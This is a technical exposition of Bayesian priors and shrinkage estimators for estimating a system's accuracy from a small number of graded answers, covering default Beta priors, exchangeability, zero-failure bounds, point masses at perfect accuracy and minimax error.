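Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, judges priors by the posterior median. He works on drug trials, where the decision to continue often depends on the posterior probability that a response rate exceeds some threshold. For such decisions, the share of the posterior on each side of the raw proportion matters, and a default prior can shift that share even in a fairly large sample.

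After 39 correct answers out of 40, the posterior probability that the true accuracy is below 39/40 is 73% with the uniform prior, 57% with Jeffreys' prior and 37% with Haldane's. Grading more answers does not bring these probabilities to 50% if the number of errors stays at one. With the uniform prior, the probability rises toward 74% as n grows.

Kerman's solution uses an approximation for the median of a Beta distribution, (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3). If the prior is Beta(a, a), the posterior median is approximately

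(s + a − 1/3)/(n + 2a − 2/3)

Setting a = 1/3 cancels the extra terms and leaves s/n. A Beta(1/3, 1/3) prior therefore gives a posterior with about half its probability on each side of the raw proportion. In the example, the probability below 39/40 is 50.8%, which is nearly as far from 50% as it can be for any sample with both correct and wrong answers.

By the same formula, the uniform prior counts as 4/3 extra answers when estimating the median, and Jeffreys' prior counts as 1/3 of an answer. Haldane's prior counts as minus 2/3 of an answer, so it pushes the median away from one half.

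The neutrality applies only to the median. The posterior mean still shrinks toward one half, from 0.20 to 0.235 for one correct answer out of five. Achieving this balance also requires an extreme prior, with 53% of its probability on accuracies below 0.1 or above 0.9, and 21% on accuracies below 0.007 or above 0.993. More fundamentally, centring the posterior on the raw proportion makes sense only if the raw proportion is a good estimate. With five graded answers and some idea of what similar systems can do, an evaluator may have good reason to think it is too high or too low. Kerman regards all these priors as weakly informative and offers his as a default for cases where no specific knowledge is available.

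### Exchangeability, Johnson and Carnap

All four defaults start from a distribution over p. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti started from the answers instead. A sequence of answers is exchangeable for an evaluator if its probability depends only on how many answers are correct. Four correct answers followed by a wrong one would then be as probable as a wrong answer followed by four correct ones. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption if the evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes the questions.

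De Finetti proved that if an unlimited sequence of answers is exchangeable, the share of correct answers approaches a limit. The probability of any score is then the binomial probability averaged over some distribution of that limit, as Zabell explains. The limit is p, and its distribution is the prior. An evaluator who judges the answers exchangeable is therefore committed to some prior, even if they never write it down, and can ignore everything about the sequence except s and n. The theorem does not determine which prior, or even require a Beta distribution. For example, the earlier prior with only two possible accuracies, 0.5 and 0.9, also makes the answers exchangeable.

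The sequence has to be unlimited. Suppose an evaluator knows that a system will get exactly 10 of the 15 questions on a benchmark right, but not which ones. If four of the first five answers are correct, the probability that the next one is correct is 6/10, down from 10/15 at the start. Each correct answer uses up one of the ten, so the updating rule has the usual form but with a prior strength of −15. A negative strength is impossible in an unlimited sequence.

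W. E. Johnson, a Cambridge philosopher, described exchangeability in 1924, before de Finetti's work appeared. In an article published after his death, he added an assumption that narrows the choice of prior. Suppose a grader marks each answer wrong, partly correct or fully correct. Johnson's postulate is that the probability that the next answer is fully correct depends only on how many answers have been graded and how many of them were fully correct, and likewise for the other two marks.

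This is enough to show that the probability rises in equal steps. If two records of the same length differ only in one answer, which is partly correct in the first and fully correct in the second, both contain the same number of wrong answers, so the next answer is equally likely to be wrong in either case. The three probabilities add up to 1, so going from the first record to the second raises the probability of "fully correct" by as much as it lowers the probability of "partly correct". By the postulate, the increase can depend only on the count of fully correct answers and the decrease only on the count of partly correct ones. These counts can vary separately, because wrong answers can make up the rest of the total, so the increase and decrease can always be equal only if both are constant. For an unlimited exchangeable sequence whose answers are not independent, the prior must then be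 a Dirichlet distribution, and the probability of a fully correct answer has the form (count + a)/(n + k).

The argument does not work when the only marks are right and wrong, because the number of wrong answers is always n − s and Johnson's postulate therefore places no restriction on the prior. The equal steps then have to be a separate assumption, which leads to a Beta prior by the result of Diaconis and Ylvisaker. The postulate is also questionable when there are three marks. A system with four partly correct answers probably has a better chance of a fully correct one than a system with four wrong answers, yet the postulate gives both the same chance. Johnson himself did not think it applied everywhere.

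The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later worked on many of the same questions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he had read Johnson's discussion of exchangeability and taken notes on it, but had forgotten this by the late 1940s. Carnap wanted a logic that would determine how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. One of his problems was that "treat all cases equally" is ambiguous. Four graded answers can form 16 sequences of correct and wrong but only five scores. If all 16 sequences are equally probable, the fourth answer has a 1/2 probability of being correct whatever the first three results were, so the evaluator never learns from earlier answers. If the five scores are equally probable, that probability is 4/5 after three correct answers, as with the uniform prior.

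Carnap's "continuum of inductive methods", published in 1952, includes both of these and everything between them. For right-or-wrong answers, the probability that the next one is correct is

(s + λ/2)/(n + λ)

Here λ has the same role as k, and the prior mean is fixed at 1/2. Haldane's prior corresponds to λ = 0, Kerman's to 2/3, Jeffreys' to 1 and the uniform prior to 2. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2 whatever the evidence.

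If we accept exchangeability and equal steps, these results determine the form of the estimate, but they do not determine k, because every positive value satisfies the same conditions. The value of k sets how much we can infer from one answer about the next. When the prior mean is 1/2 and the first answer is correct, the probability that the second is also correct is (1 + k/2)/(1 + k). This is 0.67 for the uniform prior, 0.75 for Jeffreys' and 0.80 for Kerman's. The right value of k depends on how widely accuracy varies among systems of the kind under test, which we cannot work out by logic alone.

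### Default priors in small samples

Kass and Wasserman think of default priors as conventions, like the default options in a computer program. They warn that when samples are small relative to the number of unknown quantities, "it is dangerous to put faith in any 'default' solution". In large samples the data outweigh the prior, so any reasonable default will do.

The worst examples in their survey involve many unknowns at once, and the problem is much milder when estimating a single accuracy. After four correct answers out of five, the four defaults give estimates between 0.71 and 0.80. This 9-point spread is smaller than the posterior standard deviation of 16 points under the uniform prior, so the choice between the Jeffreys and uniform priors is probably not an evaluator's main concern.

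The more serious risk is that all four priors are symmetric around one half, so their estimates can agree closely and all be wrong. If the questions are research-level problems that most systems fail, a prior mean of 0.5 is too high, and comparing one symmetric prior with another will not reveal this. Kass and Wasserman similarly say that comparing two default priors may reveal more about the priors than about the data. In their view, the only completely reliable way to find out what a suitable informative prior would do is to try one.

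### Reporting a range of estimates

To check how sensitive the estimate is to the prior mean, an evaluator can hold k fixed and move the mean from 0 to 1, which raises the estimate by k/(n + k). This change does not depend on the score, so it can be calculated before any answers are graded. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Prior strength (k) | 5 answers | 20 answers | 100 answers |
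|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 29 | 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 67 | 33 | 9 |

The statistician Peter Walley proposed reporting the whole range of posterior means instead of choosing a value of m. As Bernard explains in his tutorial on the method, the evaluator updates every Beta prior of strength k and reports the lowest and highest posterior means, which are s/(n + k) and (s + k)/(n + k). For four correct answers out of five with k = 2, the range is 4/7 to 6/7, or 0.57 to 0.86.

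Before any grading, Walley's range runs from 0 to 1, which arguably expresses ignorance better than an estimate of 0.5. A single symmetric prior gives 0.5 both before grading and after 500 correct answers out of 1,000, even though there is much more evidence in the second case. With k = 2, Walley's range shrinks to 0.499 to 0.501 after those 1,000 answers. Splitting wrong answers into two categories does not change the range.

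The evaluator still has to choose k. As k approaches 0, the range shrinks to the raw proportion, and as k grows without limit, the range stays at 0 to 1 however many answers come in. Bernard suggests 1 or 2. One argument for setting k to at least 1 comes from the dispute about stopping rules. After eight correct answers out of ten, the posterior probability that p is at most one half is 2.0% with Haldane's prior, 2.6% with Jeffreys' and 3.3% with the uniform prior. The priors with k = 1 give a range from 1.1% to 5.5%, which contains all three figures and the results of the usual significance tests, whether the plan was to stop after ten answers, at the eighth correct one or at the second error.

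Walley's range of 0.57 to 0.86 shows how far the estimate depends on the prior mean. It is not a credible interval, because it has no stated probability of containing the true accuracy. With 100 graded answers and k = 2, the range is only 2 points wide, while the standard error for a system with p = 0.8 is 4 points. A range is also less useful than a single number when the evaluator has to submit a forecast or choose between systems.

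An evaluator with partial knowledge can narrow the range of estimates by ruling out some prior means. If the evaluator is confident that m lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the same four correct answers out of five with k = 2 give estimates from 0.71 to 0.83. Without such knowledge, narrowing the range to 5 percentage points takes 19 × k graded answers, which is 38 for k = 2 and 190 for k = 10.

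## When every answer is right or every answer is wrong

A perfect score contains no wrong answers, so any estimate of how often the system is wrong has to come from the prior. After n correct answers out of n, a Beta(a, b) prior gives

estimated error rate = 1 − posterior mean = b/(n + a + b)

When all n answers are correct, the numerator of the estimated error rate consists entirely of the prior's imaginary wrong answers. The estimate is 1/(n + 2) with the uniform prior and 1/(2n + 2) with Jeffreys' prior. Grading more correct answers lowers both estimates but increases the ratio between them. The first is 1.6 times the second after 3 correct answers, 1.96 times after 50 and almost exactly twice after 1,000.

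A few real errors remove most of this disagreement, as the estimated error rates after 50 graded answers show.

| Wrong answers out of 50 | Uniform | Jeffreys' | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.92% | 0.98% | 1.96 |
| 1 | 3.85% | 2.94% | 1.31 |
| 10 | 21.2% | 20.6% | 1.03 |

Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017), in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood*, compare 40 successes in 75 trials with 75 in 75. They say the prior needs more care in the second case if the differences between probabilities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 matter in practice. Someone who only wants to know whether a system is usually right can ignore a gap of one percentage point, but someone who plans to ask it 10,000 questions should expect 192 errors under one prior and 98 under the other.

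Gelman and colleagues call it incoherent to use a default prior and replace it with a more careful one only if the answers are all correct or all incorrect, though they accept that real analyses often work this way. Every record meets that condition after one answer, so an evaluator who followed the policy consistently would need the more careful prior from the first answer.

When all n answers are right, Haldane's prior gives no proper posterior, because the area under p^(n − 1)/(1 − p) is infinite near p = 1. Reporting the raw proportion anyway means estimating the error rate as zero. But a system that errs once in 200 answers on average has a 61% chance of getting 100 out of 100 right. Its chance of getting 1,000 out of 1,000 right is 0.67%, which *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates for an event with the same probability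 of 0.005.

When every answer is wrong, swapping a and b in the same formulas gives the estimated accuracy. For ten wrong answers out of ten, the estimated accuracy is 8.3% with the uniform prior and 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior.

### The rule of succession

If all n graded answers are correct, the uniform prior gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next answer is also correct. This is Laplace's rule of succession. For the system that got three out of three, the probability is 80%.

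Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026) quote Laplace's own example, the sunrise, in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*. Laplace dated the start of history to 5,000 years earlier, counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise the next day. This follows the rule, which implies odds of n + 1 to 1 after n successes and no failures.

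Laplace's sunrise example started a long debate, although he added that the odds of another sunrise would be far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. His calculation treats each sunrise as a draw with a fixed, unknown probability and assumes the observer knows about it only from past sunrises. Few people have ever known so little about the sun. An evaluator testing a new system on an unfamiliar kind of question is closer to that position, but usually still knows something about similar systems.

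Martin and colleagues object that the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior are both meant to express ignorance but give different estimates, 0.80 and 0.875, after three correct answers out of three. Their alternative needs no prior. It scores each value of p by how compatible it is with the results, then chooses the estimate with the smallest worst-case expected squared error, given those scores. When every answer is correct, this estimate generally lies between the other two. The proposal therefore matters more for the foundations of statistics than for the number an evaluator would report.

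### The chance of a longer run

Users often care about more than the next answer. After n correct answers, the posterior density under the uniform prior is (n + 1)p^n. If we knew p, the chance that the next r answers are all correct would be p^r. Averaging this over the posterior gives

(n + 1) × ∫ p^(n + r) dp = (n + 1)/(n + r + 1)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The result is one half when r = n + 1. After 50 correct answers, there is an even chance that the next 51 will all be correct.

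Treating the posterior mean, 51/52, as the true accuracy gives a probability of (51/52)^51, or only 37%, for 51 correct answers in a row. The correct probability is higher because p may be much closer to 1 than its mean, which would make a long run of correct answers very likely.

The same formula works for a benchmark of fixed size. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, assume that the number of successes among N items is equally likely to be anything from 0 to N. If n items chosen at random all succeed, the chance that all N would succeed is (n + 1)/(N + 1). A system that correctly answers all 50 questions drawn at random from a 200-question benchmark therefore has a 51/201, or about 25%, chance of a perfect score on the whole benchmark.

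As r grows, the chance of an unbroken run of r correct answers falls to zero, however many correct answers came first. Singpurwalla and Lai, writing with the software failures of the Boeing 737 Max in mind, asked when a long series of successful tests could certify a system for use. They argue that experimenters would balk at the chance falling to zero. One of the priors they consider is Beta(1, 0.1), whose density rises steeply near 1. After 50 successes, it gives a 59% chance of 10,000 more without a failure, compared with 0.5% for the uniform prior. But this prior puts 63% of its probability on success rates above 99% before any testing, so most of the confidence comes from the prior. The chance of an unbroken run still falls to zero as r grows, but more slowly.

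### Fifty answers without an error

Suppose a system gets 50 out of 50. Engineers would call this a zero-failure test, and besides an estimate of the error rate they usually want an upper bound. With the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the error rate is below e is

1 − (1 − e)^(n + 1)

For n = 50, this reaches 95% at e = 5.7%. With Jeffreys' prior, the bound is 3.8%.

The non-Bayesian bound is the error rate e at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance. For 50 answers, solving (1 − e)^50 = 0.05 gives 5.8%. For n answers and small e, (1 − e)^n is close to exp(−en), and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. This approximation, called the "rule of three", gives 6% for 50 answers.

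| Method | Estimated error rate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| Jeffreys' prior | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| Rule of three | none | 6.0% |

The uniform prior gives the same upper bound on the error rate as the exact non-Bayesian method would give with one more correct answer, so the two bounds are always close. Jeffreys' prior requires much less evidence. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, an evaluator needs 298 correct answers in a row with the uniform prior but only 191 with Jeffreys'.

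An upper bound is a poor substitute for an estimate. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, describe a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then saw no preventable deaths among 50 patients, when the national rate was 1 in 100. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, which makes it seem that the new treatment might be worse. Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose an estimate of 2/(5n), or 0.8%, which approximates the value that minimises the largest expected error. They also warn that combining several upper bounds makes the result even more pessimistic.

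They then read the 0.8% as a sign that the change reduced the risk, but the data are too weak to support that. If the risk had stayed at 1%, the hospital would still have had a 61% chance of seeing no such deaths among 50 patients.

The rule of three bounds the average number of errors in a second test of the same size, and the actual number varies around that average, as Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) point out in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*. It is therefore also a mistake to treat 3/n, the upper bound on the error rate, as a forecast that the second test will produce at most three errors.

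With the uniform prior and a large n, the chance of no errors in the second test is about 1/2, the chance of exactly one is about 1/4, and each further error halves the probability. The chance of three or fewer errors is therefore 15/16, or 93.75%, just short of 95%. The chance of four or fewer is 31/32, or about 97%, so Tuyl and colleagues suggest a "Rule of Four" for the number of errors.

### The dispute over the prior

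Tuyl and colleagues think the uniform prior is the best default for zero counts. They found that, among the common defaults, only the uniform prior and Zellner's agree with the rule of three, which they count in the uniform prior's favour. For more than two categories, Tuyl (2017) argued in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* that a proposed "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some counts are zero, and that there is no need to depart from the uniform prior.

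After 50 correct answers and no errors, the posterior probability that the error rate is below 0.1% is 5% with the uniform prior and 25% with Jeffreys' prior. A perfect score on 50 answers is only weak evidence for an error rate of 0.1% over one of 1%, since its chance is 95% in the first case and 61% in the second. Most of the gap between the two posterior probabilities comes from the steep rise of Jeffreys' density near p = 1. An evaluator with no reason to expect near-perfection should probably prefer the uniform prior here. The uniform prior's agreement with the rule of three is a weaker argument for it, because it matters only to someone who already accepts that rule as the standard.

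Winkler, Smith and Fryback reject both defaults in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Their first example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the old risk. Symmetric Beta(a, a) priors with a between 0 and 1 give bounds anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%, so calling them "noninformative" is misleading. These priors also put a 50% probability on more than half of all patients having a reaction, which no radiologist would believe.

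Instead, Winkler and colleagues set the prior mean to the old agent's 0.15% and assume a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Beta(0.042, 27.96), which has a strength of 28, fits both judgments. After the 167 patients, the posterior mean is 0.022% and the upper 95% bound is 0.11%. When they vary the strength from 1 to 5,000 and keep the prior mean fixed, the bound never rises above 0.4%.

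These figures may be too optimistic. The estimated risk falls to a seventh of the old agent's, although an agent with the old risk would have had a 78% chance of causing no reactions in 167 patients. The estimate falls this far because the fitted prior puts more than 70% of its probability on risks below 1 in 100,000. Someone could easily agree with both of the judgments used to fit the prior without believing that. An evaluator who fits a prior this way should also check how much probability it puts on very small error rates.

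Their second example shows how caution can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for genetic metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The family wanted to know the probability that she had the disorder. About 1 baby in 250,000 has it, and the test detects 99.9% of cases, so the answer depends on the false-positive rate.

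The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for the false-positive rate. At that rate, we would expect about 58 false positives for every true case, so the probability that Casey had the disorder is less than 2%. This bound is meant to be conservative, but overstating the false-positive rate makes the disorder look less likely, which is not cautious for the baby. The raw proportion is no better, because it gives a false-positive rate of zero, which makes the disorder certain.

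Winkler and colleagues consulted medical experts and chose a Beta(1, 999) prior for the false-positive rate. With this prior, the posterior mean is 1/14,000, which implies about 18 false positives per true case and a 5.3% probability of the disorder after a positive test. They recommend that analysts be "candid" instead of conservative, by using all the available information, keeping the whole posterior, and applying caution only when making the decision.

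The default priors still give different answers after 13,000 results. The uniform prior gives Casey a 4.9% probability of having the disorder, and Jeffreys' prior gives 9.4%. The uniform prior happens to come close to the informed prior's answer here, because both priors have the same b in the error-rate formula and 13,000 results outweigh the rest of the prior. But for the contrast agent, the uniform prior would have given an estimated risk of 0.6%, four times the old agent's.

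### Allowing for perfect accuracy

No Beta prior can make it probable that a system is perfect. A Beta distribution spreads its probability over a continuous range, so the value p = 1 has probability zero. The posterior is another Beta distribution, so this stays true after any number of correct answers. Lee (2020) notes in *Resolving the induction problem* that the philosopher C. D. Broad made this criticism of Laplace in 1918. According to Laplace's analysis, the sun will almost certainly rise tomorrow but has no chance of rising forever.

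The remedy is to give p = 1 some probability of its own, called a "point mass", and spread the rest over the other values. In *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) credit three articles by Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys, published between 1919 and 1923, with the idea of giving a general law its own prior probability. In 1932 Haldane combined a point mass with a continuous density, which is different from the Beta(0, 0) prior named after him.

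Suppose an evaluator gives p = 1 a prior probability of w and spreads the remaining 1 − w uniformly. A perfect system gets n out of n with certainty. Under the uniform part, the chance is the average of p^n, which is 1/(n + 1). A perfect score therefore multiplies the odds of perfection by n + 1:

posterior odds that p = 1 = (n + 1) × w/(1 − w)

With w = 1/2, the probability that the system is perfect after n correct answers and no wrong ones is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace's rule gives the same expression for the probability that the next answer is correct. The probability that the system is perfect rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one correct answer, 3/4 after two and 4/5 after three. After three correct answers, the next is correct with probability 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 4/5 = 0.96, compared with 0.80 under the uniform prior alone.

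After 50 correct answers, the results depend heavily on w.

| Prior probability that p = 1 | Posterior probability that p = 1 | Estimated error rate | Chance that the next 1,000 answers are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.92% | 5% |
| 1% | 34% | 1.27% | 37% |
| 50% | 98% | 0.04% | 98% |

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the size of the point mass is arbitrary and that the data cannot determine it. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) likewise calls the choice of size the crucial question. The objection is fair, but leaving out the point mass is also a choice. It sets w to exactly zero, and no evidence can then change that value.

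Lee's own solution avoids choosing w and leads to complete confidence that p = 1 whenever every answer so far is right, even if there has been only one. One of the priors it implies is Beta(1, 0), which has no imaginary wrong answers. Costa replies that Lee's solution is a rule for when to accept a hypothesis and does not measure how strongly to believe it. As an estimate of accuracy, the solution has the same fault as the raw proportion, which is also 1 after a single right answer.

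Whether w should be above zero depends on the system. A point mass at p = 1 makes sense for a program that multiplies whole numbers, which may well be perfect, but it would make the estimate far too high for a person answering varied medical questions, who is almost certainly not perfect. A point mass at p = 0 makes sense for problems that may be entirely beyond a system. If half the prior probability is on p = 0, ten wrong answers out of ten reduce the estimated accuracy to 0.7%, compared with 8.3% under the uniform prior.

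A point mass also makes the estimate sensitive to a single wrong answer. With w = 1/2, the estimated accuracy after 50 correct answers is 99.96%. If the next answer is marked wrong, even by mistake, that rules out p = 1, leaving only the uniform part of the prior, and the estimate drops to 51/53, or 96.2%.

Even a long perfect record can't distinguish between two hypotheses that both guarantee it. Martin and colleagues recount Karl Popper's version of this argument, in which the ratio of the two hypotheses' probabilities remains the same as in the prior. For example, a system might be right about everything, or it might be right about everything except questions in Finnish. If all the test questions are in English, it will get a perfect score either way, and the evaluator's relative confidence in the two hypotheses will be the same after 1,000 answers as before the first.

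## When shrinkage reduces the average error

Suppose a system's true accuracy is 0.7 and many evaluators each grade ten of its answers. Their raw proportions of correct answers average 0.7. Their posterior means under a uniform prior average 0.667, but are typically closer to 0.7 than the raw proportions are, because they vary less from one evaluator to the next. If the true accuracy is 0.95, the same prior makes the typical error larger.

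### Bias and variance

The mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and p over repeated samples, splits into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average, and the bias is the difference between that average and p. The raw proportion has no bias, so its mean squared error is its variance, p(1 − p)/n.

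Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, works out both parts for the posterior mean, (s + mk)/(n + k). The constant mk does not affect the scatter. The number correct, s, has a variance of np(1 − p), and dividing s by n + k divides its variance by (n + k)². Since s averages np, the bias is

(np + mk)/(n + k) − p = k(m − p)/(n + k)

Squaring the bias and adding the variance gives

mean squared error = [np(1 − p) + k²(m − p)²]/(n + k)²

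A larger k reduces the variance and, unless m equals p, increases the squared bias. For p = 0.7 and ten graded answers, a uniform prior lowers the standard deviation from 0.145 to 0.121 but introduces a bias of −0.033. The root mean squared error falls from 0.145 to 0.125.

The table gives this root mean squared error for ten graded answers.

| True accuracy (p) | Raw proportion | Jeffreys' | Uniform | Beta(8, 2) |
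|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.307 |
| 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.144 | 0.132 | 0.170 |
| 0.7 | 0.145 | 0.133 | 0.125 | 0.088 |
| 0.8 | 0.126 | 0.118 | 0.117 | 0.063 |
| 0.95 | 0.069 | 0.075 | 0.094 | 0.083 |

A Beta(8, 2) prior halves the error for a system whose accuracy equals the prior mean of 0.8, but more than doubles it for a system whose accuracy is 0.2. The two default priors change the error much less in either direction.

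All three priors do worse than the raw proportion at p = 0.95. The variance of the raw proportion is proportional to p(1 − p), which is small when p is near 1, so shrinkage can remove little of it. But the uniform prior lowers the estimate by 7.5 points on average, which raises the average estimated error rate to 12.5% when the true rate is 5%. A prior centred on one half is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who expects very accurate systems, at least with so few answers.

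The posterior mean can be closer to the true accuracy than the raw proportion in most samples and still have a larger average squared error. A system with p = 0.95 gets ten out of ten 60% of the time. The posterior mean is then 0.917, which misses by 3.3 points, while the raw proportion misses by 5. In the other samples, the posterior mean is further off. After a single wrong answer, it drops to 0.833 and misses by 11.7 points, against 5 for the raw proportion. Squaring the errors gives these larger misses most of the weight in the average.

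### The condition for shrinkage to win

Shrinkage has the smaller mean squared error when

[np(1 − p) + k²(m − p)²]/(n + k)² < p(1 − p)/n

Multiplying both sides by n(n + k)² and cancelling n²p(1 − p) leaves nk²(m − p)² < p(1 − p)(2nk + k²). Dividing by nk² gives

(m − p)² < p(1 − p)(2/k + 1/n)

Shrinkage reduces the average error when the prior mean is close enough to the true accuracy, p. A weaker prior can be further off and still help. With ten answers, a uniform prior reduces the average error for p between about 0.14 and 0.86. The range is 0.09 to 0.91 for Jeffreys' prior and 0.53 to 0.94 for Beta(8, 2).

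Grading more answers barely changes the range of true accuracies p over which the uniform prior reduces the average error. However large n becomes, the range narrows only to 0.15 to 0.85. But the prior's effect on the error becomes much smaller. At p = 0.95, the uniform prior adds 2.6 percentage points to the root mean squared error with ten answers and less than 0.01 points with 1,000.

Shrinkage reduces the average error if the prior mean is within √(1 + 2n/k) standard errors of p, using the standard error of the raw proportion. For ten answers and a uniform prior, this limit is 3.3 standard errors. A prior mean of 0.5 is 1.4 standard errors from an accuracy of 0.7, so shrinkage helps there, but it is 6.5 from an accuracy of 0.95, where shrinkage increases the error. Samaniego and Reneau (1994) found the general version of this rule, which covers any estimate that averages an unbiased estimate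 with a prior guess. Neath and Langenfeld (2012), in *A Note on the Comparison of the Bayesian and Frequentist Approaches*, conclude from it that shrinkage of any strength reduces the average error if the prior mean is within one standard error of the truth, and that weak enough shrinkage still does so if the prior mean is badly wrong.

The second consequence is of limited practical use. With m = 0.5, p = 0.95 and ten answers, shrinkage reduces the average error only if the prior strength k is below 0.48, and every default prior that shrinks the estimate has a larger k. The best k is p(1 − p)/(m − p)², which is 0.23 here and reduces the root mean squared error only from 0.0689 to 0.0681. Calculating this k also requires knowing p.

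No estimator has the lowest average error at every accuracy p. When p = 1, the raw proportion is always exactly right, so any method that reports less than 1 after a perfect score does worse. But Hoff notes that every weighted-average estimate with fixed weights and a prior mean strictly between 0 and 1 is "admissible", meaning that no other estimator, including the raw proportion, does at least as well at every p and better at some. Choosing an estimator therefore requires some view about which accuracies matter.

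### Averaging over many systems

One such view is the prior itself. Suppose an evaluator tests many systems whose true accuracies really do follow the Beta(a, b) prior. Under that distribution, p(1 − p) averages m(1 − m)k/(k + 1) and (m − p)² averages m(1 − m)/(k + 1), which is smaller by a factor of k. Substituting these into the two error formulas gives

raw proportion: m(1 − m)k/[(k + 1)n]

posterior mean: m(1 − m)k/[(k + 1)(n + k)]

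Shrinkage multiplies the average squared error by n/(n + k). With ten answers, the error falls by a sixth, from 1/60 to 1/72, if accuracies are uniformly distributed, and by half if k = 10. Shrinkage still increases the error for very accurate systems, but under the assumed distribution there are too few of them to outweigh the reductions for other systems.

The calculation uses only the mean and variance of the true accuracies, so the reduction in error is the same for any other distribution with the same mean and variance. Getting the mean wrong matters more than getting the shape wrong. For example, if the systems follow Beta(18, 2), with an average accuracy of 0.9, but the evaluator uses a uniform prior, the root mean squared error over all the systems after ten answers each is 0.103, compared with 0.093 for the raw proportion. The correct prior would have given 0.053.

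Grading several systems at once does not guarantee that shrinkage reduces the error either. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* describe Stein's paradox: with normally distributed data, pulling estimates of three or more unrelated averages toward a common point can reduce the total squared error whatever the true values are. But Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026), in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method*, cite a 1971 result by Johnson that no shrinkage estimator is uniformly better for several binomial probabilities.

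### The smallest worst-case error

An evaluator without a trustworthy distribution of accuracies might prefer to guard against the worst case. The minimax estimator does this by minimizing the largest mean squared error over all values of p.

To find it, Hoff looks for a Beta prior whose error is the same at every p. Since mk = a, the numerator of the mean squared error expands to

(k² − n)p² + (n − 2ak)p + a²

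The mean squared error is the same at every p if k² = n and 2ak = n, where k = a + b. These conditions give a = b = √n/2. The posterior mean is then (s + √n/2)/(n + √n), and its mean squared error is 1/[4(√n + 1)²].

The estimator's constant error proves that it is minimax. If another estimator had a smaller worst-case error, its error would be below the constant at every p, and so would its average error over the Beta(√n/2, √n/2) prior. But no estimator has a smaller average error than the posterior mean under its own prior. Hoff compares this to a game in which the statistician picks an estimator and an adversary picks the prior. The adversary's best choice is Beta(√n/2, √n/2), which concentrates near one half, where accuracies are hardest to estimate.

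Two of the default priors are each minimax for one sample size, Jeffreys' prior for a single graded answer and the uniform prior for four.

The table gives the raw proportion's root mean squared error at p = 0.5, where it is largest. The last column lists the accuracies at which the minimax estimator has a lower error than the raw proportion.

| Graded answers (n) | Prior strength (√n) | Raw proportion, worst case | Minimax, every p | Minimax is better for p between |
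|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.158 | 0.120 | 0.17 and 0.83 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.29 and 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.00500 | 0.00495 | 0.43 and 0.57 |

This is a reasonable trade-off for ten answers. For 100, the minimax estimator reduces the error by half a percentage point at p = 0.5 but more than doubles it at p = 0.95, from 0.022 to 0.045. Kempthorne (2016), in *Minimax Procedures*, notes that in the limit of large n, the minimax estimator is worse than the raw proportion at every accuracy except one half. The ratio of its mean squared error to that of the raw proportion approaches 1/[4p(1 − p)], which is 1.6 at p = 0.8 and 5.3 at p = 0.95.

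Averaging the squared error over all accuracies equally leads to the same conclusion. The Carnegie Mellon notes give the raw proportion's average as 1/(6n) and point out that this is smaller than the minimax estimator's constant error when n is large. This holds for 20 answers or more. The posterior mean under a uniform prior has an average of 1/[6(n + 2)], which is lower than both at every sample size except four, where it is identical to the minimax estimator.

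The minimax prior, like the prior from Jeffreys' rule, depends on the evaluator's grading plan. Extending a test from 100 to 400 answers would double its strength. There is little reason to use the minimax prior as a default for large samples.

### Which fixed priors lower the worst case

The raw proportion's largest mean squared error is 1/(4n). An evaluator might accept a fixed prior that lowers this maximum, even if it doesn't minimize it. Nguyen and colleagues worked out which pairs (a, b) lower it. Their analysis depends on whether k² is larger or smaller than n, because the p² term in the error's numerator has the coefficient k² − n.

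If k² is at least n, the error is largest when p is 0 or 1. The worst case is then the larger of a² and b², divided by (n + k)², and the prior improves on the raw proportion when

2√n × max(a, b) < n + k

If k² is less than n, the error curve bends the other way. It peaks at an accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 when ak and bk are both below n/2, and otherwise at one of the ends. For a peak at an end, the test is the same inequality. For a peak in between, the condition is

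4a²n + n(n − 2ak)²/(n − k²) < (n + k)²

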